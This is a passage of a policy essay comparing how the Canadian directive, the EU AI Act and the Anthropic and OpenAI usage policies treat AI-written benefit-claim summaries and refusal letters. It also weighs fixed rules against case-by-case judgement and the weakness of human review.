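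Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers about 97 federal institutions and the systems they have developed or bought since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It still applies when an officer makes the final decision.

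According to the scope guide, the directive covers a summary of client information for officers who determine eligibility. It doesn't cover a summary of a news article for colleagues, or software that only applies a legal age limit of 18. It also doesn't cover brainstorming or drafting documents if they don't affect anybody's rights.

The Canadian test is easier to apply than the European one. A department only has to ask whether the officer will see the summary while deciding, and does not have to predict whether it will materially influence the decision, as a European supplier does.

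The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system's impact before using it, publish the results, notify clients before decisions and offer them a way to challenge the outcome. The AI could still wrongly write in a summary that an applicant resigned, but the applicant would at least have a reason to ask what the summary said.

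The directive still does not cover some important decisions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit, is exempt under its own legislation.

Whether the directive covers the refusal letter is less clear. The Government of Canada's guide to generative AI excludes routine correspondence from the directive. If the officer supplies her decision and reasons, the AI is only drafting. If she types "refuse this claim" and the AI supplies the reasons, the letter may justify the refusal on grounds she never considered, and the applicant would then have to appeal against those grounds. That seems closer to supporting a decision than to routine correspondence.

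### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

AI companies set their own conditions on use, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had new ones by late November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists 11 high-risk areas, including legal and medical advice, investments and tax, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates this version to 12 November.

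When a customer uses Claude to recommend something about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the recommendation, a licence if the law requires one for the work, and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for it. The individual must be told that AI was involved, but need not be told which model. A doctor who uses Claude to draft a reply that changes a patient's dose would have to review the reply and tell the patient that AI was involved.

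Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarising, as long as the output isn't itself the recommendation. It also exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. It requires human review before a customer refuses or reduces a public benefit, but not before the customer grants one in full. This makes some sense in Rudner's terms, because an applicant usually loses much more from a mistaken refusal than from a mistaken grant. But a mistaken grant can also hurt the applicant if the government asks for the money back after she has spent it.

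OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas are similar to Anthropic's and include essential government services. The policies don't specify what qualifications the reviewer needs. They call for a licensed professional only when someone builds or offers an AI tool to give other people tailored advice that requires a licence. The previous version, which Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice" without such a professional and didn't mention building tools.

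The policies also impose no general duty to tell the person affected. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts outside Europe (businesses have separate terms), are stricter. Users may not use what ChatGPT generates about somebody in any way that could affect her legally or materially, so an officer who ran the file through her own ChatGPT account would break the terms. Users also may not claim that a human wrote the output. Taken literally, this means a groom breaks the terms if he tells his bride that he wrote the vows that ChatGPT generated.

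Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act lets a publisher choose between review and disclosure. Anthropic normally requires both, and OpenAI requires only review for high-stakes actions. Telling an applicant that AI was used gives her a reason to question the decision, but it doesn't correct any errors. A good review may correct them, though she can't tell whether one took place.

### One file under five rules

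| Rule | AI summary of the file | AI-written refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(4) | Not covered, because it is internal | Not covered, because it is private correspondence |
| EU Article 6, from December 2027 | High-risk unless the supplier can justify an exemption | Probably not high-risk if the officer has already decided |
| Canadian directive | Covered | Not covered if it is routine correspondence, but doubtful if AI supplies the reasons |
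| Anthropic | Exempt, unless it recommends an outcome | Exempt if it only carries out the officer's decision |
| OpenAI | Allowed if a person reviews the refusal | Probably needs a person's review before it goes out |

Only the Canadian directive clearly covers the sentence that led to the applicant losing her benefit. Anthropic's policy would require review and disclosure if the summary ended with "not eligible". Without those words the summary is exempt, even though an officer who reads "resigned" may still conclude that the applicant is not eligible.

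The rules are generally less strict about the letter, because the officer has already made the decision. But a refusal letter also explains how to appeal. If the AI writes that the applicant has 60 days to appeal when the law allows 30, she could miss the deadline and lose a case she would have won. The officer could check the deadline in seconds, much as someone could have checked the titles in Deloitte's citations.

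### Why a fixed list can work better than judgement

In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared laws written as rules, such as a speed limit, with laws written as standards, such as "drive safely". A rule takes more work to prepare, because somebody has to determine the right speed in advance, but it is easier to follow and enforce. Rules are therefore most worthwhile for situations that occur often and in much the same form, which describes benefit claims far better than eulogies or reports on cracked bridges.

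The officer also knows from the category what to do before she opens the file. Unlike a patient's message, a claim for unemployment benefit is easy to classify without reading it. The officer doesn't have to estimate the stakes herself, which helps because she would save time by judging them low.

Enforcement is also easier, because an auditor can check whether a department published its assessment and notified applicants. It is much harder to judge whether an officer was careful enough for a claim of a given size.

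These advantages are weaker for the companies' categories. The Government of Canada warns public servants that OpenAI forbids decisions about public assistance, but OpenAI's current usage policies allow them with human review. OpenAI announced its latest changes only 30 days before they took effect. A department that relies on its supplier's terms to define high-risk work may find that the definition has changed.

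The company can suspend a customer who breaks its rules, but it usually can't see whether a qualified person read the output. The applicant isn't a party to the contract, so she probably can't enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users. The rules are still useful because many customers will follow them, but these limits are a reason not to treat them as a substitute for law.

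### Different stakes under the same heading

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that any rule is a generalisation, so it will cover some cases outside its purpose and miss some within it. A one-off payment of $20 towards a bus fare is a public benefit, so a rule on public benefits would cover it even though little is at stake. A landlord's letter ending a tenancy is on Anthropic's list under housing, but a reference that loses somebody a new flat may not be on any list.

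Lawmakers can reduce this problem by grading the requirements within a category. The Canadian impact assessment assigns each system to one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. However, it grades the system rather than the individual claim, so an officer's tool has the same level whether a claimant has savings or will be evicted if the payment is a week late.

People who judge each case separately also make mistakes, so Schauer's objection isn't decisive. The better approach is the one that leads to fewer harmful mistakes. Fixed categories are likely to work well where cases are similar and officers are rushed, but they work badly for a message of condolence, which isn't on any of these lists and arguably shouldn't be.

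### Giving the task another name

Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the purpose that the supplier specifies, and the supplier then decides for itself whether an exemption applies. A company that sells summarising software to benefits offices would rather not have its product classified as high-risk, so it might describe the product as a "file organiser" and call its summaries preparatory.

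The Act makes this harder in several ways. The supplier has to record its reasoning, and Enzai reports that under the draft guidelines, a contract that forbids high-risk use won't help a supplier whose marketing promotes it. An authority that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding eligibility can also take on the supplier's legal duties. Still, the company that benefits from a borderline exemption is the first to check whether it applies.

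Users can relabel their work too. Anthropic's exemption for carrying out a decision applies only if a person made the decision, but an officer who glances at the summary, clicks "refuse" and asks for a letter can say that she decided. The Canadian approach makes this harder because it covers a summary whatever the department calls it and however long the officer thinks about it. It also creates more paperwork for harmless summaries, and some departments may give up useful tools to avoid that paperwork.

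### When review becomes a signature

Every rule in the table except Article 50(4) relies at some point on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, and even that article allows review instead of a label. The officer has to open the file to notice that the applicant didn't resign, but the department bought the software so that she wouldn't have to read the whole file. If the department gives her five minutes per claim, she may approve summaries all day without being able to tell whether they are right.

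Most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed each serious error, although they were well qualified to find it. A rule that calls for a qualified reviewer, as Anthropic's does, wouldn't have excluded any of them.

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. They also let agencies and suppliers pass the blame to the overseeing officer. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system.

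Article 50(4) gives publishers a reason to say that somebody reviewed a text, because readers trust writers less when they disclose AI use. The European Commission is clear that a cursory approval doesn't count as review, but a regulator can't tell from the published page whether an editor spent an hour on it or ten seconds.

A department could test how well its officers catch errors in AI summaries by planting some. Suppose it adds false statements to 40 summaries, mixes these in with the rest, and corrects the statements before any decision goes out. If officers catch 12, their catch rate for such errors is about 30%, and probably between 18% and 45%. The department could then compare the errors they miss with the errors they make when they read the file themselves. If the AI summaries do worse, requiring an officer's signature hasn't made them safe enough to use.
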